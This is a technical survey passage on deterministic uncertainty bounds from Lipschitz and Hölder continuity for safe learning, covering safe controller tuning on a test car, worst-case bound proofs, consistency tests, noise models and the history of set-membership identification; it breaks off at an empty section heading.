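# Deterministic uncertainty bounds from Lipschitz or Hölder continuity for safe learning

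## Regression with bounded noise and the problem of staying safe while learning

Deterministic uncertainty bounds are an upper and a lower curve between which an unknown function must lie. Engineers compute them from a finite set of noisy measurements and from preset limits on how fast the function can change and how wrong any measurement can be. The limit on change is usually Lipschitz continuity or a weaker condition, Hölder continuity. The method is called Lipschitz interpolation, nonlinear set membership or kinky inference. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), Milanese and Novara explicitly introduced it to system identification (the building of models of machines and processes from data) in 2004, and Calliess extended it to Hölder-continuous functions in 2014. It is mainly used to decide what a machine can try next without damage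 when nobody has an exact model of the machine.

### Tuning a controller when every trial must be safe

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned the three adjustable parameters of a steering controller while the test car, an Opel Astra, drove laps of a closed course at about 55 km/h on the straights. After each lap they recorded the car's largest sideways distance from its planned path, which was not to exceed two metres on any lap. The safety margin is two metres minus this distance, and it has to stay at or above a threshold h, here zero. They also set a second limit. On the longest straight they injected a virtual path error of one metre, to imitate a gust of side wind, and required the car's turning rate afterwards to stay below 0.2 radians per second. A setting that holds the bends tightly can still make the car oscillate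 on the straight, which the first limit would not catch.

No one has a formula for the margin as a function of the controller's parameters. The margin depends on the drive train, the wheels and the damping, which differ from car to car. Engineers therefore usually treat the whole loop of car and controller as a black box. They choose a setting x, run a lap and record a number. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review covering 110 hardware studies, describes this approach. The engineer need not know the control law, so the approach also works for proprietary controllers.

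The review distinguishes *constrained* optimization, where only the final setting has to respect the limit, from *safe* optimization, where every trial has to respect it. Some work falls between the two and allows a fixed number of failures. Constrained optimization makes sense when a failed trial only wastes time. Safe optimization is needed when a failure could mean a car leaving its track or a chemical reactor passing its critical temperature.

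### The regression model

Let f be the unknown function, in the example the margin as a function of the controller setting. After n trials the engineer holds n data points (x_i, y_i), where each x_i is a list of D numbers and

y_i = f(x_i) + e_i, with |e_i| ≤ E.

The term e_i is the measurement error, or noise, and E is the noise bound. The error need not be random. In *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, Calliess (2017) notes that it can represent sensor noise, systematic error such as numerical approximation, and even uncertainty about the input.

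"Safe" can mean two things in this model. Fiedler, Menn and their co-authors require f(x) ≥ h, a condition on the underlying function, while Stenger and colleagues apply the limit to the noisy value that the trial produces. If e_i is pure sensor error, the condition on f is the right one, since f(x) is what physically happened. If e_i includes a real gust of wind, the car's true margin on that lap is f(x) + e_i, which can fall below h by as much as E even when f(x) ≥ h. Requiring f(x) ≥ h + E prevents this, but it leaves less room to explore, and the user has to recognize that the noise includes real disturbances.

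### Why measurements alone are not enough

Suppose the car has one adjustable parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and has kept a margin of about a metre at settings 0.3 and 0.5. These measurements do not constrain the margin at 0.4, because for any number v, however low, some function fits both data points and equals v at 0.4. Requiring the function to be continuous or even smooth does not help. An infinitely differentiable spike that is zero outside the interval from 0.39 to 0.41 can be added to any candidate without changing its fit to the data, and more samples would only require a narrower spike.

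A numerical limit on steepness rules out the spike. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, state that no algorithm can solve the safe tuning problem without additional assumptions, and *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) makes the same point about learning how a system moves. A limit on steepness is not quite enough, because it restricts differences between values but not their overall level. The engineer therefore also needs at least one setting known to be safe before the first trial, typically a cautious hand-tuned one.

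### Lipschitz and Hölder continuity

A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x',

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x'),

where d is a metric, that is, a way of measuring distance between inputs. The function sin(3x) qualifies with L = 3, since its slope never exceeds 3 in size. Any larger number also satisfies the definition. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, call the smallest one that works the *best* Lipschitz constant, and a safety argument goes through with any L at least that large.

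In their first experiment on the car, with one parameter, Menn and colleagues set the constant to L = 4 for the margin, so changing the parameter by a tenth of its range could change the margin by at most 0.4 metres. Suppose the margin measured on one lap is 1.2 metres, with an error of at most 0.1 metres. The true margin is then at least 1.1 metres, and every setting within 1.1/4 = 0.275 of the tested one, on either side, is also safe. A single lap can therefore establish that up to 55% of the range is safe.

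Some functions have no finite L. The speed of water leaving a tank grows with the square root of the water level, and near an empty tank the square root climbs very steeply. Take f(x) = √|x|. Between 0 and 0.01 it rises by 0.1, an average slope of 10; between 0 and 0.0001 the average slope is 100, and it grows without limit as the interval shrinks. Hölder continuity covers such cases. It requires

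|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ H · d(x, x')^α

for a constant H and an exponent α greater than 0 and at most 1. The square root satisfies this with H = 1 and α = 1/2, because √a ≤ √b + √(a − b) whenever a ≥ b ≥ 0, as squaring both sides confirms. With α = 1 the condition is Lipschitz continuity again. Exponents above 1 are of no use, as only constant functions satisfy them on an interval.

The weaker Hölder condition gives looser bounds near the data. At a distance of 0.01 from a data point, a function with L = 1 can change by up to 0.01, while one with H = 1 and α = 1/2 can change by up to 0.1. To reduce that to 0.01, the engineer has to sample within 0.0001, a hundred times closer. On a bounded domain, every Lipschitz function is also Hölder continuous for every α < 1, with a suitably large H, so a cautious user can always choose a smaller exponent and accept looser bounds.

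### What kind of guarantee, against what kind of noise

A deterministic guarantee holds for every function and every sequence of errors that the assumptions allow. In a high-probability guarantee, the function f is fixed and the noise is random, and the bounds contain f at every input and after every trial with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.01 and a manufacturer tuned a thousand cars this way, the bounds could fail somewhere in about ten of the runs even if every assumption were true.

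A deterministic bound still depends on its assumptions. If L is too small, the bound can fail on any run, and there is no δ to indicate how often. Menn and colleagues argue that no learning method can offer safety without assumptions, and that practitioners normally cannot prove these assumptions but must at least be able to judge whether they are realistic. On that view, a 99% guarantee based on believable assumptions may well be more valuable than a deterministic guarantee based on doubtful ones.

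The noise can also be modelled as either worst-case or random. Under a worst-case model, the errors can take any values between −E and E, in any order. For example, a sensor might read 0.1 metres too high on every lap, and averaging a hundred laps would not reduce that error. Under a random model, the errors are drawn from a probability distribution, often independently, and repeated measurements then provide more information. Huang and colleagues assume independent errors that stay within a bound but have a positive probability of falling arbitrarily close to either limit. Uniform and truncated Gaussian noise both satisfy this assumption.

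Bounded random noise is a special case of worst-case noise, so deterministic bounds stay valid under it. The added statistical assumptions help prove how quickly the bounds tighten. They play the same role in set-membership identification, a family of methods that keep every model that is consistent with the data and the noise bound. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) describes the aim of these methods as finding the model with the smallest worst-case error. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) notes that the method still applies to non-random noise as long as the bound is valid, but that most analyses of how fast it converges on finite data assume random noise.

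Gaussian noise fits neither version of the bounded model, because a large enough error will eventually exceed any E. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) extends the set-membership framework to unbounded noise by bounding the sample covariance of the errors instead of each individual error. Whether a hard E fairly describes a real sensor depends on the sensor and cannot be determined by mathematics alone.

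Calliess defends the worst-case view for control in particular. A controller's data come from states its own actions have led the system to, and its next prediction concerns the states the system visits next, so the independence that statistical theory often relies on is typically absent. He concedes that worst-case bounds may be more conservative.

### Gaussian processes and the RKHS norm

The main alternative is the Gaussian process (GP), a probabilistic model that treats the unknown function as random. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance between the values at x and x'. Given data, the prediction at x is the mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, where K holds the covariances among the sampled inputs, k(x) holds those between x and the samples, y holds the measurements, and σ² is the assumed noise variance.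 The variance at x is k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x), which is small near the samples and generally larger away from them. Safe-tuning algorithms commonly use the mean plus or minus β standard deviations as their bounds. For a fixed function, however, these bounds have a proven guarantee only if β is large enough, and computing such a β requires information beyond the data.

The standard formulas for β contain the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), so the user has to supply an upper bound on that norm. Every kernel generates such a space of functions, and the norm measures a function's size and roughness in it. For a finite sum f = Σ a_i k(·, c_i), the squared norm is Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(c_i, c_j), so with a kernel scaled to k(c, c) = 1, a single bump of height a has norm |a|. For many common kernels, rapid oscillation makes the norm large. Fiedler and colleagues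 examined the known characterizations of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Guessing a high value offers little reassurance, because it is hard to tell what counts as high.

That contrast is the main argument for building safety on L and E. An engineer can picture a rate of change and can often estimate a sensor's error. But L is harder to bound than to picture. Stenger and colleagues write that finding an upper bound is "not trivial" and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Their caution carries some weight because Menn and Trimpe, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop the Lipschitz-based alternative.

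### Two uses of a bound

In safe optimization, such as the car example, the algorithm uses the bound to choose the next trial. It tries only settings where the lower bound guarantees f(x) ≥ h, and among these it looks for better performance or for measurements that would enlarge the safe set. Each trial is a complete experiment, and the algorithm picks the inputs.

In safe control, the unknown function gives a system's next state from its present state and the control input, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The controller uses the bound to predict the next state and must keep the state within limits at every step. Zuliani, Soloperto and Lygeros (2023), in *Convergence guarantees for adaptive model predictive control with kinky inference*, study this case for model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first and plans again. They assume that the Hölder constants are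 known and that the controller can measure the full state. They do not use Gaussian processes because bounds that hold only with a certain probability cannot guarantee that hard constraints are met.

The uncertainty band has to meet stricter requirements in control than in optimization. A lower bound can be enough to certify a controller setting, but a predicted state usually has to stay within limits on several sides. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the state is known only to within r, the Lipschitz condition alone lets that uncertainty grow to L · r one step later, before the model's own uncertainty is added. With L = 2, it can grow by a factor of 32 in five steps. The data can also be poorer, because a system in a steady state keeps producing nearly the same measurement.

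### Valid and still useful

Larger values of L and E make the bounds safer but less useful. In their second vehicle experiment, with all three parameters free, Menn and colleagues raised L for the margin from 4 to 10. The illustrative lap with a guaranteed margin of 1.1 metres would then certify only settings within 0.11 of it, a ball that fills about 0.6% of the three-dimensional search space. With L = 4 and one free parameter, the same lap certified up to 55% of the range. If the engineer had kept L = 4 when the true constant was 10, the larger region could have contained settings that send the car off the track. Measuring L first is difficult because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the trials needed to estimate it already have to be safe. The evidence therefore has to show when anyone knows L (or H and α) and E well enough to trust the band, and whether the band at those values is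 still narrow enough to act on.

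## Worst-case proofs: bounds from a Lipschitz constant

### From one measurement to a band

Take a single data point (x_1, y_1). The noise bound places f(x_1) between y_1 − E and y_1 + E, and the Lipschitz condition limits how far f can move from that value on the way to another input x. Together they give

y_1 − E − L · d(x, x_1) ≤ f(x) ≤ y_1 + E + L · d(x, x_1).

For a function of one variable, the upper limit is a V with its lowest point at y_1 + E, and the lower limit is an upside-down V with its highest point at y_1 − E. For a function of two variables, the limits are cones.

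Every data point supplies such a pair of limits, and f has to respect all of them at once. At each x, only the smallest upper limit and the largest lower limit matter:

u(x) = min_i [y_i + E + L · d(x, x_i)]

l(x) = max_i [y_i − E − L · d(x, x_i)]

These are the upper and lower bound functions. The half-width at x is (u(x) − l(x))/2.

Suppose L = 1 and E = 0.1, and an engineer has measured 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.8 at x = 1. The reading at 0 confines f(0.4) to the range from 0.5 to 1.5, and the reading at 1 confines it to the range from 1.1 to 2.5. Both ranges hold, so f(0.4) lies in [1.1, 1.5], with a half-width of 0.2. The nearest reading alone gives a half-width of 0.5.

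The distant reading helps because the two readings differ by 0.8 over a distance of 1, close to the most that L = 1 allows, so the function has to climb at nearly its maximum rate for most of the way. If both readings had been 1.0, the band at 0.4 would be [0.5, 1.5], and the second reading would not narrow it. The band's width therefore depends on the measured values as well as the sample locations. The variance of a GP with a fixed kernel and noise level depends only on the locations, so it would be the same in both cases.

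Deciding whether an input is safe requires only the lower bound. The condition l(x) ≥ h holds when at least one data point satisfies d(x, x_i) ≤ (y_i − E − h)/L, so the safe set is a union of balls around the samples, with larger balls where the measured margin is larger. With h = 1 in the example, the reading at 0 does not certify any input, since the lower bound is only 0.9 even at x = 0. The reading at 1 certifies every input within 0.7 of it, including 0.4.

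### Why no narrower band is valid

The derivation shows that f lies between l and u. These bounds are the tightest that the same information allows, because u and l are themselves functions that could have produced the data.

To see that u is L-Lipschitz, take two inputs x and x' and let i be the data point that attains the minimum at x'. Then

u(x) ≤ y_i + E + L · d(x, x_i) ≤ y_i + E + L · d(x', x_i) + L · d(x, x') = u(x') + L · d(x, x').

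The middle step uses the triangle inequality. Swapping x and x' gives the same inequality in the other direction, so |u(x) − u(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x'). The argument for l is the same with the signs reversed.

It remains to check that u and l fit the data. At a sampled input x_j, u cannot exceed y_j + E, because data point j is one of those in the minimum and its distance to itself is zero. But u must also not fall below y_j − E. That requires y_i + E + L · d(x_i, x_j) ≥ y_j − E for every i, or, rearranged, y_j − y_i ≤ 2E + L · d(x_i, x_j). The lower bound leads to the same inequality with i and j exchanged. Both functions therefore fit every reading to within E exactly when

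|y_i − y_j| ≤ 2E + L · d(x_i, x_j) for all pairs i, j.

This is the consistency condition. It must hold if a feasible function f exists, since f differs from each of the two readings by at most E and changes by at most L · d(x_i, x_j) between their inputs. If any pair violates the condition, the feasible set is empty and either L or E is wrong. If no pair violates it, u and l are both feasible. The true value at any input x could then be as high as u(x) or as low as l(x), so a narrower band would exclude a feasible function. In the example, the readings differ by 0.8, and the condition permits a difference of up to 1.2.

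Every value between l and u is possible too, because a weighted average of u and l is also L-Lipschitz and fits the data. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) state this for exact data in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*. Conversely, any L-Lipschitz function that stays inside the band fits all the readings, so the band and L together contain all the information from the measurements.

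The band alone does not capture how L limits the difference between neighbouring values. In the example, f could be 1.5 at x = 0.4 or 1.11 at x = 0.41, but not both, because it would then fall by 0.39 over a distance of 0.01, which is faster than L allows. A controller that lets neighbouring values vary independently within the band stays safe but is more cautious than it needs to be.

The consistency condition also tests the assumptions. For a given E, the smallest Lipschitz constant that the data do not contradict is the largest value of (|y_i − y_j| − 2E)/d(x_i, x_j) over all pairs, or zero if that is negative. For the two readings above it is 0.6. Novara plots this constant against the noise bound in the lecture slides *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*. The data rule out any combination of L and E below the curve, and future data may still refute one above it, a point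 for which Novara cites the philosopher Karl Popper. A function with a slope of 3 somewhere between 0 and 1 could have produced the same two readings, so the test can reject L = 0.5 but cannot establish L = 1.

Software can still produce a curve when the test fails. *Smoothing Lipschitz functions* (Beliakov, 2007) adjusts the readings until they agree with the chosen constant, using linear or quadratic programming depending on the assumed noise. Sanjuan and colleagues choose the adjusted values and the constant together. They show that with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small misfits and linear for large ones, the fitted constant is always smaller than the one the raw readings would require, unless that was already zero. Such smoothing can improve predictions, but it cannot restore a deterministic guarantee, because the failed test means one of the assumptions is false, and a constant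 that the method has deliberately shrunk is a poor choice for an upper limit on steepness.

### The best prediction and its error

Suppose the prediction at x must be a single number c. Since f(x) could equal u(x) or l(x), the worst-case error is the larger of u(x) − c and c − l(x). This error is smallest when c is the midpoint of the interval from l(x) to u(x), where it equals half the interval's width. In the example, the midpoint at x = 0.4 is 1.3, which is wrong by at most 0.2. Predicting 1.0, the value of the nearest reading, could be wrong by 0.5.

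The midpoint function m also minimizes the worst-case error over the whole domain, and it does so for every L_p norm ‖·‖, such as the root mean square (p = 2) or the largest value (p = ∞). Let g be any other predictor. Because u and l are both feasible, the worst-case error of g is at least ‖u − g‖ and at least ‖g − l‖. It is therefore at least their average, which is at least ½‖u − l‖ by the triangle inequality. The midpoint achieves this value because |f(x) − m(x)| never exceeds half the gap between u(x) and l(x). Novara calls the minimum, ½‖u − l‖, the radius of information.

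The noise bound cancels out of the midpoint:

m(x) = ½ min_i [y_i + L · d(x, x_i)] + ½ max_i [y_i − L · d(x, x_i)].

An engineer can therefore compute the prediction without knowing E, and Huang and colleagues define Lipschitz interpolation in this form. Only the guarantee around the prediction requires E. The assumptions assign no probabilities to values in the band, so the midpoint is not the most likely value.

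The nearest sample limits how wide the band can be. If x_j is the sample closest to x, then u(x) is at most the upper limit from x_j and l(x) is at least the lower limit from x_j, so the half-width is at most E + L · d(x, x_j). The half-width equals this bound at every input when all readings are the same, so identical readings are the least informative.

The largest such distance, the covering radius, gives a guarantee before any measurements are taken. With samples at the planned inputs, the half-width will be at most E plus L times the covering radius everywhere. For exact data, Beliakov's (2005) manual, *Programming library liblip for multivariate scattered data interpolation*, gives L times the covering radius as the best possible error bound. For samples at 0 and 1 on the interval between them, the covering radius is 0.5, so the advance guarantee is 0.6. With the actual readings of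 1.0 and 1.8, the half-width was at most 0.2 everywhere on the interval.

### How noisy readings can beat the noise bound

A single reading cannot give a half-width below E, but several readings can. Suppose the engineer measures twice at the same input and obtains 1.0 and 1.15, with E = 0.1. The true value lies in both [0.9, 1.1] and [1.05, 1.25], so it lies in [1.05, 1.10], and the half-width is 0.025. For repeated readings at one input, the half-width is E − (y_max − y_min)/2. If two of these readings differ by exactly 2E, one error was +E and the other −E, and f is known exactly at that input.

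Nearby samples have the same effect if their readings differ by more than L times the distance between them. With L = 1, readings of 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.15 at x = 0.05 limit f(0) to between 1.0 and 1.1, a half-width of 0.05.

Repeated readings narrow the band only if they differ. A hundred readings of exactly 1.0 leave the half-width at 0.1, since a constant sensor offset could have produced them all. Readings narrow the band most when their errors are near the limits. If the engineer set E so generously that the noise never comes close to it, the band at a sampled input stays wide no matter how often the measurement is repeated.

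Gaussian errors eventually exceed any E. Two neighbouring readings can then differ by more than the consistency condition allows, which leaves the feasible set empty. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes a related problem. A curve that passes through every reading is wrong by at least the largest error, and under Gaussian noise the largest error grows without limit as data accumulate.

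They fix this by splitting the data into reference points and a separate averaging set, giving each reference point the mean of readings taken close to it, and applying the midpoint formula to these means. For a function with L = 1 and an accuracy parameter of 0.1, each mean uses 100 readings from within 0.05 of the reference point. Because averaging replaces the hard noise bound, the resulting error bound holds at all inputs simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than with certainty.

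### From extension theorems to system identification

For exact data, the two bound functions long predate their use in engineering. McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, and Whitney, in a footnote the same year, considered functions whose values are given only on part of a space. The theorem now called the McShane–Whitney extension theorem states that a function satisfying the Lipschitz condition with constant L on that part can be extended to the whole space with the same constant.

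Gutev (2024) traces the history of these formulas in *On Real-Valued Functions of Lipschitz Type*. McShane and Whitney used the lower bound function with E = 0. In 1955, Czipszer and Gehér used the upper one to give another proof of the theorem, and remarked that every extension with constant L lies between the two functions. All four aimed to show that an extension exists, and the gap between the smallest and largest extensions, which matters most for safety, was a by-product.

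Numerical analysts in the 1970s studied the gap itself. In *optimal recovery*, the task is to find the prediction with the smallest worst-case error, given finitely many values of a function and a class that contains it. *Optimal interpolation* (Gaffney and Powell, 1976) belongs to this line of work and cites a manuscript by Micchelli, Rivlin and Winograd on the optimal recovery of smooth functions. This literature had treated mainly the scalar case, according to Milanese and Novara's 2002 conference paper, *Set Membership Estimation of Nonlinear Regressions*.

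In *Set membership identification of nonlinear systems*, the Turin engineers Novara and Milanese (2000) applied the idea to noisy data from machines, seeking bounds on a function of several variables. They offered the tightest bounds, which they considered computationally demanding in high dimensions, and more conservative bounds based on neural networks, which require less computation. They illustrated the approach on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion.

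In their 2002 paper, which contains the full proofs, Milanese and Novara assume that f is continuously differentiable and that its gradient has norm at most a known constant L. They prove that if the feasible set is not empty, u and l are the tightest bounds on f. Because u and l have kinks, they are not continuously differentiable, which leaves a small gap in the consistency test. The inequality u(x_k) ≥ y_k − E at every sample is necessary for a feasible function to exist, and the strict inequality is sufficient.

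A borderline case shows why the two differ. With L = 1 and E = 0.1, readings of −0.1, 1.1 and −0.1 at inputs 0, 1 and 2 allow only one function between 0 and 2, a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The tent is Lipschitz but not differentiable at its tip. If we assume only Lipschitz continuity, as in the proof above, the ordinary inequality is both necessary and sufficient.

In their journal paper *Set Membership Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Milanese and Novara (2004) combine the consistency conditions and the optimal bounds with an estimate that has the smallest guaranteed L_p error. They tested the method on a water heater, a mechanical system with input saturation and a vehicle with controlled suspension.

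The water-heater test in the 2002 paper used 3,000 samples of water temperature and heater voltage, recorded every three seconds. The first 2,000 were used to build the models and the last 1,000 to test them in simulation. Each model predicted the next temperature from the two latest temperatures and two earlier voltages. The midpoint model had a root-mean-square error of 0.974, compared with 1.020 for a fuzzy model and 0.798 for a neural network. Applying the midpoint formula to the neural network's remaining error lowered the network's score to 0.789. That improvement of about 1% is hardly a reason to adopt the method for prediction. The method's distinctive output is the band, but the error scores do not test whether the true temperature stayed inside it.

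Beliakov (2005), in *Interpolation of Lipschitz functions*, studied the same formulas as a numerical approximation method and gave an efficient algorithm for many variables. He proposed the midpoint as a reliable way to interpolate scattered data and compared it with radial basis functions and natural-neighbour interpolation. His formulas require exact data, so he uses smoothing for noisy data, as described above. The software package in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (2026) still uses the same pair of bounds.

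Calliess combined these lines of work in kinky inference, which covers Hölder continuity, multiple outputs, input-dependent noise levels, and prior limits on the function's values. He also analysed how estimating the constant from data affects prediction, which neither of the earlier groups had done.

### Uneven noise and other knowledge about the function

The proofs also work when the error bound differs by direction. If a sensor reads at most E_low too low and at most E_high too high, the true value at x_i lies between y_i − E_high and y_i + E_low, so the upper bound function uses E_low and the lower one uses E_high. If the sensor in the two-point example could read 0.1 too high but only 0.02 too low, the band at 0.4 would shrink from [1.1, 1.5] to [1.1, 1.42]. Its midpoint would move from 1.3 to 1.26, so the formula without E would need a correction of (E_low − E_high)/2 to give the best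 prediction.

If the noise varies between readings, each data point has its own bound E_i, as Milanese and Novara allow. This must be the bound that applied at the time of the reading. Calliess instead writes the noise term as e(x), a function of the input at which the prediction is made. The two are equivalent when the noise is constant. But if a sensor is accurate at the queried input and poor at the sampled one, using its accuracy at the query would make the band too narrow.

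Known limits on the function's values can also tighten the band. In the car example the margin can never exceed two metres, so the engineer can replace u(x) with the smaller of u(x) and 2. Calliess and Beliakov both include such limits, and Beliakov also uses monotonicity. If f is known never to decrease, a reading at x_i gives the lower limit y_i − E at every larger input, however far away. With only the reading of 1.0 at x = 0, monotonicity would raise the lower bound at x = 0.4 from 0.5 to 0.9. When a controller setting clearly affects the margin in one direction, using monotonicity can certify far more than a somewhat better value of L.

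### Errors in the inputs

So far we have assumed that the inputs are exact. That is reasonable for a controller parameter set by an engineer, but less so for a system's state, which also comes from sensors. Suppose the true input lies within a distance δ of the recorded x_i. The distance from the query x to the true input is then at most d(x, x_i) + δ, so the limits become y_i ± (E + Lδ + L · d(x, x_i)). An input error of δ therefore has the same effect as additional measurement noise of Lδ. With δ = 0.05, the band in the two-point example widens from [1.1, 1.5] to [1.05, 1.55].

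This term can outweigh the sensor noise. In the water-heater test, Milanese and Novara assumed errors of up to 0.5 in the temperatures, which were both outputs and inputs, and up to 0.01 in the voltages. With their scaling of the inputs, δ is about 0.4, and multiplying it by their gradient bound of 1.49 gives about 0.6. The input errors therefore widened the band more than the output error of 0.5 did.

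The widened band is valid but not always the tightest. It is computed as if the true input could lie a distance δ from the recorded one, directly away from the query. If the limits apply to each coordinate separately, the possible inputs form a box, and only its corners are that far from the recorded input. Suppose two coordinates can each be wrong by 1 and the query lies 5 units away along one axis. The formula allows for a distance of 5 + √2 ≈ 6.41, but the farthest possible input is only √37 ≈ 6.08 away. Milanese and Novara state that their bounds are optimal with input errors included, but in cases like this one the bounds are slightly wider than necessary.

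### Choosing how to measure distance

The proofs use only the symmetry of the distance and the triangle inequality, so they hold for any metric. The choice of metric is therefore part of the assumption. If one input is a voltage and another a temperature, one volt and one degree are equal steps under an unweighted Euclidean distance, and L has to be large enough for whichever input has the stronger effect.

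Milanese and Novara instead weight the coordinates. They fit a neural network to the data and use its largest partial derivative in each coordinate to estimate the largest partial derivative of the unknown function. They then use these estimates to rescale the inputs. As limits on the partial derivatives, the estimates define a box of allowed gradients, whereas a bound on the gradient's weighted length defines an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid inside the box leaves out allowed gradients near the corners, and one around the box includes gradients that the limits exclude.

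For the heater, they used the inner ellipsoid's scaling, enlarged by the gradient bound of 1.49. A function whose four partial derivatives all reached their estimated limits at the same input would have a weighted gradient length of 2, which exceeds this bound and puts the function outside the assumed class. The bound was still well above 1.1, the smallest value that passed the consistency test, but this margin does not prove that the bound is valid.

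If an engineer has trustworthy limits L_k on the individual partial derivatives, the approximation is unnecessary. On a box-shaped domain, changing one coordinate at a time shows that f is Lipschitz with constant 1 in the metric

d(x, x') = L_1 |x_1 − x'_1| + … + L_D |x_D − x'_D|,

where the subscripts here number the coordinates. The bound functions then apply directly.

Calliess, like Sanjuan and colleagues, also allows some weights to be zero, so that different inputs can be at distance zero from each other. Giving a coordinate zero weight amounts to assuming that it has no effect on f. Sanjuan and colleagues choose the weights by their prediction error on past data. This is sensible for forecasting, but weights that give good predictions on average can still understate how strongly a coordinate affects f in rare cases.

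### Local constants

A single L has to cover the steepest part of the function, so it makes the band too wide everywhere else. Milanese and Novara reduce this excess width by modelling the function first. They choose any approximation f_a, such as a neural network, and apply the bounds to the remainder f − f_a, using the differences y_i − f_a(x_i) as readings. If L_r is large enough to be a Lipschitz constant for the remainder, then f lies within the remainder's band shifted by f_a, even if f_a is inaccurate.

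In the two-point example, take f_a(x) = 1 + 0.8x, which passes through both readings, and suppose the remainder has L_r = 0.2. This is equivalent to bounding the slope of f between 0.6 and 1.0. At x = 0.4 the half-width falls only from 0.2 to 0.18, but at x = 2, outside the data, it falls from 1.1 to 0.3. These tighter bounds require a much stronger assumption, because L_r = 0.2 rules out functions that fall after x = 1, which L = 1 allows.

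For the heater, this approach reduced the gradient bound from 1.49 to 0.26. But f_a is evaluated at the recorded input, while the machine responded to the true one, so E must also cover the change in f_a caused by input error. Milanese and Novara kept the same noise bounds for both heater models.

Beliakov instead lets the constant vary with the input. If M(x) limits the steepness near x, f can change between two inputs by at most the smallest integral of M along any path connecting them. This smallest integral is itself a distance, so the earlier proofs apply with L = 1. Suppose the steepness limit is 1 up to x = 0.5 and 5 beyond it. Between 0 and 0.4 the function can then change by at most 0.4, whereas a global constant of 5 would permit 2.0. Beliakov's library fits an approximation to the differences between readings instead of computing these integrals, so its local bounds hold only if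 the data already contain the steepest changes.

### The cost of one query

Evaluating u and l at one input requires calculating n distances over D coordinates and taking a minimum and a maximum, so the work grows in proportion to n · D. In 2002, Milanese and Novara reported less than a few seconds per prediction on a personal computer for series of up to a few thousand data. Calliess argues that the operations are simple enough for a basic embedded microcontroller. There is no model to refit, so a new reading only has to be added to the list. Checking its consistency takes one comparison with each earlier reading.

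Beliakov's library also offers a faster method whose query time grows logarithmically with n. He recommends the direct calculation for most purposes, because the faster method works with only one distance and its preprocessing becomes impractical beyond about four variables. Both u and l have kinks wherever the data point that determines the bound changes, which is a problem for controllers that rely on gradients. Huang and colleagues point to a smooth reformulation by Maddalena and Jones (2020) for that case.

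With noisy data, the list can often be shortened without changing the band. If another reading gives an upper limit at x_i that is no higher than y_i + E, then by the triangle inequality data point i cannot lower u at any input, and the program can drop it from the minimum. The corresponding test applies to the lower bound. In the two-point example, a reading of 1.3 at x = 0.1 would be redundant for u, because the reading at 0 already limits f(0.1) to at most 1.2. It would still raise the lower bound at 0.1 from 0.8 to 1.2, so f(0.1) would have to be exactly 1.2.

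## Worst-case proofs: bounds for Hölder-continuous functions

### A power of a distance is still a distance

The Lipschitz proofs used only the symmetry of the distance d and the triangle inequality. They also cover Hölder-continuous functions if d(x, x')^α has both properties for every α between 0 and 1. Symmetry is immediate, but the triangle inequality needs a short proof.

Take two numbers a, b ≥ 0, not both zero, and let s = a + b. Since a/s lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power of at most 1 cannot make it smaller, so (a/s)^α ≥ a/s. The same holds for b/s. Adding the two inequalities gives (a^α + b^α)/s^α ≥ 1, or

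(a + b)^α ≤ a^α + b^α.

Now let z be any third input and set a = d(x, z) and b = d(z, x'). The ordinary triangle inequality gives d(x, x') ≤ a + b, and therefore

d(x, x')^α ≤ (a + b)^α ≤ d(x, z)^α + d(z, x')^α.

Calliess derives the same inequality from the more general fact that g(a + b) ≤ g(a) + g(b) for every nonnegative concave function g with g(0) = 0.

A Hölder function with constant H is therefore a Lipschitz function with constant H under the distance d^α, and its bound functions are

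u(x) = min_i [y_i + E + H · d(x, x_i)^α]

l(x) = max_i [y_i − E − H · d(x, x_i)^α].

These bounds are again the tightest possible, and their midpoint again has the smallest worst-case error. The readings are consistent with the assumptions exactly when |y_i − y_j| ≤ 2E + H · d(x_i, x_j)^α for all pairs. Fiedler and colleagues state their safety assumption for an arbitrary metric on the set of inputs, so d^α can serve as the metric and H as the constant. Software written for a general metric can therefore handle the Hölder case without new theory.

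The exponent cannot exceed 1 on an interval. Divide the stretch between x and x' into N equal steps. The condition limits the change over each step to H · (|x − x'|/N)^α, so the total change is at most

N · H · (|x − x'|/N)^α = H · |x − x'|^α · N^(1−α).

For α > 1, this bound shrinks to zero as N grows, so only constant functions satisfy the Hölder condition. When statisticians refer to Hölder smoothness above 1, they mean a bound on how fast the derivatives change.

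The same obstacle explains why Huang and colleagues, who allow any metric on the inputs, require ordinary distance on the outputs. If the distance between outputs were |y − y'|^(1/2), the Lipschitz condition would become |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L² · d(x, x')², which has an exponent of 2.

### The two readings again

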